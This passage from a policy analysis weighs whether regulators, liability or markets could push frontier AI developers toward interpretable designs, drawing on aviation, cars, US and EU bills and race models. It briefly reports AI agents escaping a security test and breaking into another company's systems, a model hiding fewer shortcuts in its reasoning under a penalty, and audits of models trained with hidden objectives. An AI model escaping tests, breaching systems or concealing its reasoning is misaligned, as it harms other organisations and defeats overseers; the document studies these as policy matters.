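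EASA's proposal requires the model to be frozen, meaning that its weights no longer change once it is in service. This would exclude the learner that Sutton expects to replace today's frontier language models, since it would never stop changing. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, for systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. That alone would exclude today's frontier language models, which are trained partly with reinforcement learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation.

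EASA also asks for explainability, and the kind it asks for depends on the audience. Engineers and accident investigators need to know why the system produced an output, while a pilot needs a short, timely indication of what it is doing and how far to trust it. EASA's 2024 guidance accepts that developers may not be able to explain the model's inner workings well enough, and lets them reduce the remaining risk with runtime monitoring, which checks whether the inputs are within the approved conditions and switches to a backup if they aren't. This is much like the Simplex architecture, so even aviation allows a wrapper to compensate for some of what nobody understands about the model.

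Few systems have tested these rules. By the end of 2025, neither EASA nor the FAA had announced approving a neural network for a function whose failure could bring down an airliner. The Swiss company Daedalean, which worked with EASA on its first studies of learning assurance, had spent years seeking approval for a more modest product, a camera system that warns pilots about other aircraft.

Developers of aircraft collision avoidance systems can manage without a neural network. The networks in the ACAS Xu benchmark are compressed copies of lookup tables. The tables take up about 2 gigabytes and the networks less than 3 megabytes, but the industry standard for ACAS Xu kept the tables. Engineers can inspect any entry in a table, and using a few gigabytes of memory for that is acceptable on an aircraft.

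### Tesla and Waymo

Tesla took the opposite approach in early 2024, when version 12 of its driver-assistance software replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a network trained on video. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the work, defended the change partly by citing the bitter lesson. A conventional system detects objects and then passes a list of them to a planner, which loses information. The list might record birds by the road but not whether they are about to cross. Elluswamy added that Tesla's network can still output readable intermediate results, such as a three-dimensional map of its surroundings. These results help engineers find faults, but the driving commands may also depend on information they don't show.

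In December 2025 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a large model whose parts are trained together and pass learned numbers to one another. The usual description of Waymo as the modular alternative is therefore somewhat out of date. But Waymo also keeps an explicit representation of objects and road layout, which makes the system's interior partly readable. A separate layer outside the model checks each planned path before the car follows it.

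US federal law doesn't favor either design. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal standard in force covers how well an automated system drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration collects crash reports and can force a recall. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas over how the cars had behaved, including running red lights. Some states require permits for driverless cars, but California's permits don't depend on the type of model. At the end of 2025, Waymo could carry passengers there without a driver, while Tesla could only test with a driver. Tesla hadn't applied for a driverless permit, so this difference isn't evidence that officials preferred Waymo's architecture. Comparing safety records couldn't isolate the effect of the architecture either, because Waymo's cars also carry lidar and radar.

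Countries that apply the UN's vehicle regulations approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. Regulation 171 covers systems that a driver supervises, and it sets conditions for maneuvers such as lane changes. Tesla complained in November 2025 that some of these rules were outdated and that following them would make its system less safe. The dispute was about permitted behavior, not the readability of the network. For cars that drive themselves, the UN's expert group agreed on the text of a new regulation in January 2026. It requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It also provides for audits, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring after approval. A readable design might make the safety case easier to write, but a manufacturer can rely heavily on test results instead.

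### When testing is enough

Part of the difference between cars and aircraft is arithmetic. If a system fails at random at a rate *r*, the amount of failure-free operation needed to show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is no higher than *r* is

−ln(0.05) / *r* ≈ 3/*r*

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts the US rate at 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving system would have to go about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no worse. A large fleet can drive that far. For an airliner, the usual target is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and showing that a design meets it would take 3 billion hours without such a failure. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years. Aviation authorities can't wait that long for operating results, so they have to examine the design.

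Credit is different because Congress wanted each rejected applicant to get an explanation. A lender can easily test a model by measuring its default rate, but a good average doesn't explain why a particular applicant was rejected.

In all three fields, the system has a narrow task, so a regulator can define a relevant factor, an approved altitude or a safe lane change. There is also a tolerable fallback, such as a scorecard that is about as accurate, a table that needs more memory, or a human driver. The fields differ more in whether a regulator must approve a design before it is used. Aviation requires this approval, and some countries require it for cars. US lenders and carmakers mostly face penalties afterwards, yet lenders still use simple models because they must explain every refusal and the simple models work.

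As with an airliner, the worst failures people worry about in a general-purpose model are too rare or too serious to measure by counting them in tests. But no one can list the model's operating conditions as EASA requires, and the analyzable alternatives are far less capable.

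## Proposals to require interpretability or verifiability of frontier models

No frontier AI law in the United States or the European Union requires developers to use a particular architecture. But several people have proposed rules about how well developers, auditors or officials should understand a model. The mildest would have companies publish how they study the internals of their models, and the most demanding would keep a model off the market until its developer had shown that it was safe.

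### Publishing interpretability work

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) for a rule that companies publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which were being more responsible. Amodei thought it was too early to make the tests compulsory, because the methods were so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require.

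A regulator could easily enforce this rule by checking that the document exists and is accurate, but a company could comply by truthfully reporting that it had barely looked inside its model. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, written by a policy fellow and published by the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that disclosure could help but might not be enough to rank companies' efforts. Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability and would probably do well in such a ranking.

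### Giving outsiders access to the computation

Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, want outsiders to be able to analyze frontier models. They complain that research on reasoning models had come to focus on China's DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave researchers no access to the internals of its better models. Publishing the weights would solve this but would also let anyone copy the model. They prefer a system in which researchers send their analysis code to the computers that run the model and get back only the results. They want NIST, the US standards agency, to set up a working group to write technical standards for this access.

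A regulator could check compliance with such a rule by having a qualified outsider run ordinary analysis tools on the model. Developers would mainly object that the model could be stolen, but limiting downloads reduces that risk. A model with 800 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1,600 gigabytes. If researchers could download one gigabyte a day, copying the weights would take more than four years. A thief could still train a cheaper imitation on the numbers the model computes internally, which might require downloading much less data.

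Auditors seem to do better with access to a model's weights and training data. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed. The training data helped a lot, though, so access to the weights alone might not have been enough.

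Bau directs the project that built the access system, and McGrath co-founded Goodfire, so both would benefit from the policy. But their proposal is modest, because it would standardize how people look inside a model and would not require that they be able to understand what they find.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

Daniel Kokotajlo asked for an industry-wide standard on readable reasoning, but its technical specification was an open question. One candidate is a cap on opaque serial depth, the number of steps a model can do without writing anything down. In the earlier example, looping some layers raised this depth from 100 to 280, so a cap of 150 would allow the ordinary design and forbid the looped one.

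This is the closest anyone could come today to writing a MISRA C rule for a frontier model, because an engineer can check it from the design and it gives a specific guarantee.

The guarantee is weak, however, because models are achieving more in each unwritten step and the text they write can still be misleading. Developers would also object to giving up looped designs that may need much less computing, especially if competitors in other countries could keep using them.

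### Requiring a minimum level of understanding

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, suggested in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that evaluators test how well developers understand their models, as well as how the models behave. Jakub Pachocki's plan for common limits on frontier training has a similar condition. Both ideas require a way to measure understanding. Hubinger discussed several candidates, such as how well a developer can predict its model's behavior in new situations, but didn't think any was ready.

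The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a softer version for government purchasing. Federal agencies would prefer more interpretable systems, especially for high-stakes uses, by treating a poor understanding of a system's inner workings as part of its cost:

adjusted cost = price + charge for opacity

Suppose an ordinary system costs an agency $10 million a year and an interpretable one costs $32 million because serving it takes 3.2 times as much computing. The agency would choose the interpretable system only if it penalized the ordinary one's bid by at least $22 million more a year for opacity, and someone would have to justify that figure to the losing bidder. The memo acknowledges that ranking systems by interpretability is currently difficult and suggests funding research on measurement first.

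### Proving safety before release

The strictest proposal is *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, which would allow companies to deploy only AI systems with a valid safety justification. For each dangerous capability on a list, the developer would have to show in advance that its system lacked the capability or could not use it. A regulator would judge whether the argument was sound, and good test results alone would not be enough.

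No one can currently give such a justification for a frontier model, for the same reasons that no one has formally verified one. The rule would therefore work as a ban. ControlAI might accept that, since the plan's first aim is to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, but a legislator who only wanted safer chatbots would object.

Other proposals require a model to pass tests instead. *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists the group's minimum conditions for a federal law. Testers would have to establish how dangerous a model's capabilities were before the public could use it, and the developer would have to add adequate safeguards. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required testing by the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before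 Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. These rules are feasible, but a developer can satisfy them with a model that nobody understands.

### What current laws require

Two articles of the EU's AI Act cover interpreting or explaining the output of high-risk AI systems, where "high-risk" refers to uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 13 requires developers to design these systems so that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when such a system plays a part in certain decisions about them. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not the system's internal computation, so a bank could comply without knowing what any neuron does.

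Separate articles of the EU AI Act cover general-purpose models. Developers have to document the architecture and their main design choices, and those with the most powerful models must also evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, lists more transparent written reasoning and quantitative safety guarantees as examples of possible safeguards, so a developer can choose others. Developers who sign the code also agree to let some outside evaluators see a model's written reasoning, if it produces any, but they don't promise to keep building models that do.

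In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In a safety framework, a developer sets out how it will identify and manage severe risks. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

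The history of these laws suggests that a rule about architecture would face strong opposition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, reports that legislators in California and New York considered making developers hire outside evaluators but dropped the idea before their bills became law. Under California's law, developers need only disclose whether they used one. Illinois did require outside evaluation. None of the three states adopted an earlier California bill's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Outside evaluation and a shutdown capability would each have cost developers far less than a new architecture.

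### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed federal proposal. It would require companies that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and had revenue above $50 million, to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Companies with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge, at least every six months, whether their precautions were adequate.

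The bill regulates process and risk, and has no rule about architecture, interpretability or readable reasoning. Two provisions concern a model's internals, but neither requires anyone to understand them. Developers must protect their models' weights from theft and tampering, and an emergency order against one model also covers later models trained on that model's "internal representations".

Some of its provisions could still lead to the use of interpretability. Verifiers would propose their own methods when applying for a license, and could lose the license if those methods became obsolete. They would have access to all the systems and information they reasonably needed, which could include the weights. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model until its developer added specified safeguards, and nothing in the text would rule out requiring a tool that reads the model's internal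 numbers.

The bill's standard for adequate precautions might even reward a model that was easier to analyze. A model's expected benefits have to outweigh its catastrophic risk, which in simplified form means

benefit > probability of disaster × harm

Suppose a model is worth $50 billion to society and a disaster it caused would cost $1 trillion. The model is acceptable if the probability of that disaster is below 5 percent. If testing can show only that the probability is below 10 percent, a cautious verifier can't approve the precautions. A design that let the verifier show it was below 1 percent would pass. But this works only if verifiers refuse to assume that an unknown risk is small, and those who depend on developers for business may be reluctant to do so.

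The July version would also have displaced the three state laws, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out. Its wording might still have let states restrict architectures, but it would have barred them from requiring developers to have an outsider certify their compliance.

### Later bills and the White House accord

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed a proposal closer to a duty on design, which would have required companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The Commerce Secretary could have asked for proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and sent in auditors, but Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, could not establish what would count as reasonable. If "reasonable"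 came to mean whatever leading developers normally do, nobody could use the standard to demand an architecture that none of them has adopted. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill relies on evaluators whom the developers may pay, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety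 backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

Two stronger bills followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with a revised FRONTIER Act that no longer overrides stronger state laws. The table shows how the main federal proposals would work, using the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

| Proposal | How officials would learn about a model | When they could stop it |
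|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Published frameworks, audits and licensed verifiers | If the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft | Proof of reasonable steps, and government auditors | If the government deems the model unsafe, subject to a court challenge |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | If the model poses a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |
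| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Unless the government has approved the release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | If the Commerce Secretary finds it unacceptably dangerous |

The last column matters for analyzability because it affects whether officials or developers are at a disadvantage when nobody understands a model. If officials have to show that a model is dangerous, a poorly understood one is harder to stop, and its developer gains little by making it easier to understand. If the developer needs approval first, that lack of understanding can delay a release, which gives the developer a reason to fund better evidence. The FRONTIER Act leans toward the first arrangement. The Secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary determination, but would have to defend the order with adequate evidence if the developer asked for a hearing.

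The SAFE AI Act gives officials the most room to regulate design. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing center, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or how much goes into building them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Officials might be able to use that power to protect readable reasoning, although Hashim and colleagues discuss it mainly as a way to stop AI from doing AI research without human involvement. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

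The companies' existing promises to the White House are about process too. Under a voluntary accord signed in September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Officials are due to publish minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by the end of January 2027.

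### Why an interpretability rule is hard to write

A ban on recursion works because a tool can check it and because it gives engineers something they want, a calculable limit on memory use. Legislators could easily write a rule about neural networks that a tool could check, but it's much harder to find one that also makes the model easier to understand.

If a rule required 99.9 percent of a model's weights to be zero, a developer could comply without changing any of the model's outputs. The developer could take an ordinary model with one billion weights, enlarge its weight tables to a trillion entries, and fill the new entries with zeros.

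A regulator might limit each neuron to ten incoming connections. Suppose the model has a neuron that adds up 10,000 weighted inputs. The developer could replace it with 1,000 units that each add up ten inputs, then 100 units that add up those results, then ten, then one. Every unit would obey the limit, but anyone trying to follow the calculation would have to read 1,111 units instead of one.

Rules based on the usual interpretability scores would also be unreliable, since researchers have obtained good scores from networks that had learned nothing. A rule that penalized suspicious wording in a model's reasoning could make that reasoning less informative. When Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning, the model mentioned a smaller share of the shortcuts it took.

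A law could instead require developers to predict their models' behavior, but then they would choose easy predictions. Say a model refuses 95 percent of a set of dangerous requests. Someone who knows nothing about its internals can predict "refuse" every time and be right 95 percent of the time. A fairer score subtracts this baseline:

score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A developer whose predictions are 97 percent accurate would score 0.4, and one that always predicts a refusal would score zero. The regulator would also have to choose the requests and keep them secret until the developer had submitted its prediction method.

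The same gap affects rules about danger. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) says that AI has "no common measuring stick" like the categories for nuclear facilities, and proposes that government agencies publish hazard levels within six months. Those levels would help officials decide which models need the most scrutiny, but not whether anyone understood a model well enough.

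### A test with planted faults

A workable standard would probably require people to find specific problems in a model, rather than to "understand" it. The regulator could train a hidden behavior into some copies of a model and ask the developer's team to determine which copies had changed and how. Some copies must stay unaltered, or the team could pass by declaring every copy faulty. A second team that could see only outputs should attempt the same task. If it did equally well, the first team's success would show only that the developer was good at ordinary testing.

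The number of copies matters. If a team finds all *n* planted faults, the regulator can be 95 percent confident that its detection rate for faults of that kind is at least

0.05^(1/*n*)

Finding 20 out of 20 faults supports a detection rate of only 86 percent. Supporting a rate of 95 percent requires finding 59 faults without a miss, and 99 percent requires 299. If preparing and investigating each altered copy cost $1 million, the test with 59 faults would cost $59 million, or about 6 percent of a $1 billion training run. The unaltered copies would add somewhat to the cost.

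Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own during training, and developers would gradually learn how the regulator plants them. The regulator would therefore have to keep changing its methods and plant faults like those found in real models. A NIST working group like the one Bau and colleagues propose could develop such a test, but it would need time. The July FRONTIER Act allowed officials only 180 days to write the minimum requirements for verifiers' assessments.

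This kind of standard would let developers choose how to build their models. A company could use an ordinary transformer and pass with post-hoc tools, or choose a readable design if that made faults easier to find. At these prices it would nearly always try the tools first, because a tenfold increase in the cost of training the same model would add $9 billion. The test would push developers toward readable architectures only if ordinary models couldn't meet the pass mark and failing kept a model off the market.

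## When competition, liability and customers would make the cost worth paying

If no regulator makes developers pass a test like that, a developer needs its own reasons to build a readable model. It would adopt a constrained design when

profit from added sales + avoided damages + engineering savings > extra computing + profit lost to delay

The two costs on the right are partly alternatives. If an analyzable architecture needs ten times the computing to perform as well, a developer can buy that computing and release on time, or keep its budget and sell a model that is about a year behind.

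### An example with invented numbers

A hypothetical developer sells $40 billion of AI services a year and spends $20 billion on serving customers, $1 billion on training and $5 billion on technical staff. Its sales triple every year, close to OpenAI's recent growth, so falling a year behind would cut them to a third of what they would have been. The example also assumes that the computing needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess.

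| Tax | Yearly cost of buying the extra computing | Delay if the developer doesn't buy it | Yearly profit lost to the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | $1.1 billion | 2 weeks | $0.9 billion |
| 10× | $53 billion | 1 year | $13.3 billion |
| 100× | $279 billion | 2 years | $17.8 billion |

Suppose the readable design saves $1.25 billion in engineering, as in the comparison with Rust. It also attracts $1 billion in sales from cautious customers, half of which is profit, and cuts the yearly chance of a $20 billion damages award from 5 percent to 2 percent, which is worth $0.6 billion. These benefits total $2.35 billion, which easily covers the cost of a 1.1-fold tax but less than a fifth of the cost of a tenfold tax. The break-even tax is about 1.3, well below the 2.25 in the Rust comparison, which included no extra serving costs.

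Waiting makes the hundredfold tax look only a little worse than the tenfold one because most of the sales are already lost. After serving its customers, the developer would have $2.2 billion left, too little to pay its staff.

Customers could close the gap by paying more, but with the tenfold tax they would have to pay about 86 percent extra for a model that is a year out of date. They would also have trouble judging what the extra money bought. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield point out that consumers can't directly evaluate the safety of aviation software either. A readable design could supply some of the missing information, but only to customers who had someone to interpret it.

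### Why two willing developers might both refuse

The lost profit in the example assumes that rivals keep using ordinary designs. If they all switched, none would fall behind the others. This table gives invented yearly profits for two developers, in billions of dollars, with A's profit first:

| | B builds a readable model | B builds an ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| A builds a readable model | 12, 12 | 3, 15 |
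| A builds an ordinary model | 15, 3 | 10, 10 |

Companies A and B would both rather earn 12 than 10. (A serious accident at one company, for example, might lead to lawsuits and strict rules for both.) But each earns more from an ordinary model whatever the other does, so they end up with 10 each.

Askell and colleagues write the choice as a comparison of expected values. If A thinks B will build a readable model with probability *p*, A should do the same when

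12*p* + 3(1 − *p*) > 15*p* + 10(1 − *p*)

which is never true. Now suppose courts or regulators cost anyone with an ordinary model $4 billion a year. The right side becomes 11*p* + 6(1 − *p*), and A should build a readable model if it is more than 75 percent sure of B. If the charge is above $7 billion, A should do so regardless of B. A charge that covers only part of the disadvantage can therefore work, provided the companies trust each other.

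The paper is about responsible development in general, and it deliberately assumes a pessimistic case in which companies care only about profit and being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better in practice, and that companies find it easier to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly. They argue that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers already make them bear more of the cost of failures. Voluntary schemes seem to need some of that pressure too. The US nuclear industry's inspection program has a better reputation than the chemical industry's, possibly because a government regulator supports it and can punish violations.

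### A race in which knowing more makes things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a single race to build the first transformative AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

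If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, they all choose

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and have a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk entirely.

In this model, the risk rises as teams learn more about capabilities. For two teams with an *e* of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the formulas give no risk when nobody knows any capabilities, 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and 42 percent when everyone knows everyone's. A leader who can see a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. Frontier developers are closest to the case where everyone knows everyone's capabilities, since their benchmark scores are public and only a few points apart. Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's loss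 curve to help developers pace themselves together, but in this model, publishing such information without an agreement could make the race more dangerous.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes one race with one winner, in which every unit of safety takes away a unit of speed. Real developers sell competing AI systems side by side and replace them often. Still, the direction of the result is plausible, because a close race makes it harder for any one company to give up a year's lead for readability.

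### Two attempts at restraint in 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of capability, whether or not other developers did the same. Version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the main justification was a collective action problem. The level of catastrophic risk depends on every frontier developer, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. That would put it in the position of the developer earning 3 in the table. Pausing and building a readable design both delay a developer, and Anthropic had publicly said it was willing to accept a delay.

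On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this makes a paid subscription less valuable.

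Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin.

The complaint doesn't establish whether the companies broke the law, but its theory would fit a joint promise to use readable architectures at least as well, because customers could say they were paying the same price for a weaker model. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for rules, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). So developers who want their competitors to adopt readable architectures too would probably be safer seeking legislation than making a private agreement. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for both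 approaches, combining collective action among developers with government measures that change their incentives.

### When it pays not to know

Liability could provide the charge on ordinary models, but its effect depends on what victims can prove:

expected damages = chance of harm × chance of losing in court × size of the award

The example's $0.6 billion saving depends on victims always winning. Suppose instead that they win only 30 percent of cases against an ordinary model, because nobody can show what went wrong inside it, but 80 percent against a readable one. The ordinary model's expected damages are then 5 percent × 30 percent × $20 billion, or $0.3 billion. For the readable model, they are 2 percent × 80 percent × $20 billion, or $0.32 billion. The readable model's developer would expect to pay slightly more in damages even though its model causes less than half as much harm.

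Toyota's source code gave the plaintiffs' experts 80,000 rule violations to count. A table of unlabeled weights offers them much less.

### Europe's new rules on proof

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it counts software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to write it into national law, but many will be late. By September, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith lawyers Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026). Austria's government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

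The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claim looks plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an easily understood form. If the company doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

A second presumption matters more for neural networks. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and doesn't require claimants to explain an AI system's characteristics to show that the difficulty exists. Finland and Sweden have proposed dropping the word "excessive", which would arguably make the presumption easier to invoke. At a Brussels meeting in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers warned that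 inconsistent national rules would increase the risk of litigation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

The company can rebut either presumption, which is where a readable design could justify its cost. If the presumptions raised the victims' chance of winning against the ordinary model to 80 percent, that model's expected damages would rise to $0.8 billion, and the readable model would save $0.48 billion a year. Being able to trace what its model did would also help a developer clear itself when the model wasn't at fault.

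Other parts of the directive weaken the incentive. A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge at the time. Developers of ordinary models will presumably try this defense, since so little is known about how those models work. The defense may become harder to use as interpretability tools improve, and Finland doesn't allow it. The directive also says that a company whose product can develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for the harm.

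Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including certified psychological harm), property damage or data loss. It doesn't cover discrimination, purely financial losses, or property or data used for professional purposes. A company would have to rely on other law if an AI agent broke into its systems. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new rules, while the center-right said that the AI Act was enough.

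### Would a court call the readable model a reasonable alternative?

In many US states, someone who claims that a product's design was defective has to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative. Courts weigh how much harm the alternative would have prevented against its cost and any loss of usefulness.

A readable frontier model would do badly on that test today. In the example, a tenfold tax costs the developer $13.3 billion a year and prevents $0.6 billion in expected harm. A wrapper, such as a classifier that adds 1 percent to the serving bill, would do much better. It costs $0.2 billion, so a plaintiff who could show that it would have prevented the same harm would have a strong argument. Ordinary product liability therefore pushes developers toward filters long before it pushes them toward new architectures. The exception is a narrow task such as credit scoring,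 where a plaintiff might be able to point to a readable model that is just as accurate.

European claimants can't rely on the comparison alone, because under the directive the existence of a better product doesn't by itself make another defective.

The best-known US case so far fits this pattern. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot over her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed over defects in the app, rather than over the ideas its characters expressed. The alleged defects included a failure to confirm users' ages, which the developer could have fixed without changing the neural network. The case settled in early 2026 without a verdict.

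### Agents that break into other companies' computers

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in California in September. The group wants a court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and isn't asking for damages, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

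It may be unclear under existing law who is responsible for such attacks, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in an existing category of US law, alongside blasting with explosives, because nobody can fully remove the risk. Anyone who carries out such an activity pays for any harm it causes, however careful they were. Under strict liability like this, a developer gains much less from not knowing what happened inside its model, because the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. The victim still has to establish whose AI caused the harm, and Porcaro cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its own agents were behind the breach.

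Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers. Even if it did work, it wouldn't specify how to reduce the risk, and developers would start with the least expensive measures.

Even under strict liability, a company also can't lose more than it owns. If a developer worth $200 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $2 billion. Askell and colleagues make the same point about catastrophes, the cases where people most want to understand the model.

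### Insurance and the RISE Act

Compulsory insurance could help with moderately large losses. An insurer that could tell safe models from dangerous ones would charge less for the safe ones, so analyzability could lower a developer's premiums every year. So far, some insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for several kinds of liability policy, that applies to almost any use of AI.

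Under these exclusions, businesses that use AI carry more of the risk. They may respond by asking developers for guarantees, which would give developers a commercial reason to produce better evidence. But insurers can't offer discounts on risks they can't price, and nobody has yet shown that readable models lead to fewer claims.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed in June 2025, would instead protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI to serve clients. In return, developers would publish documents describing how the model was trained and tested, what it is meant to do and where it fails. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

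A developer could meet those conditions at little cost without understanding its model any better. The protection would reduce the damages that a readable design could help avoid, so the bill could give developers less reason to build one. Congress could instead reward analyzability by protecting only developers that find faults planted in their models. But the protection would have to be worth a great deal. In the example, eliminating all expected damages from an ordinary model would save at most $1 billion a year.

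### Whether developers would leave

Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that private AI companies can generally relocate easily, so a national rule might lead countries to compete for them by offering weaker rules. Relocating may be harder now that frontier developers depend on enormous data centers, though they can rent computing abroad.

Whether a company can avoid a rule by moving depends on whether the rule applies where the company builds its model or where it sells it. Europe's liability directive applies to products sold in the EU. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative. To avoid the directive, a company would have to stop selling in the EU, not just move its researchers to another country.

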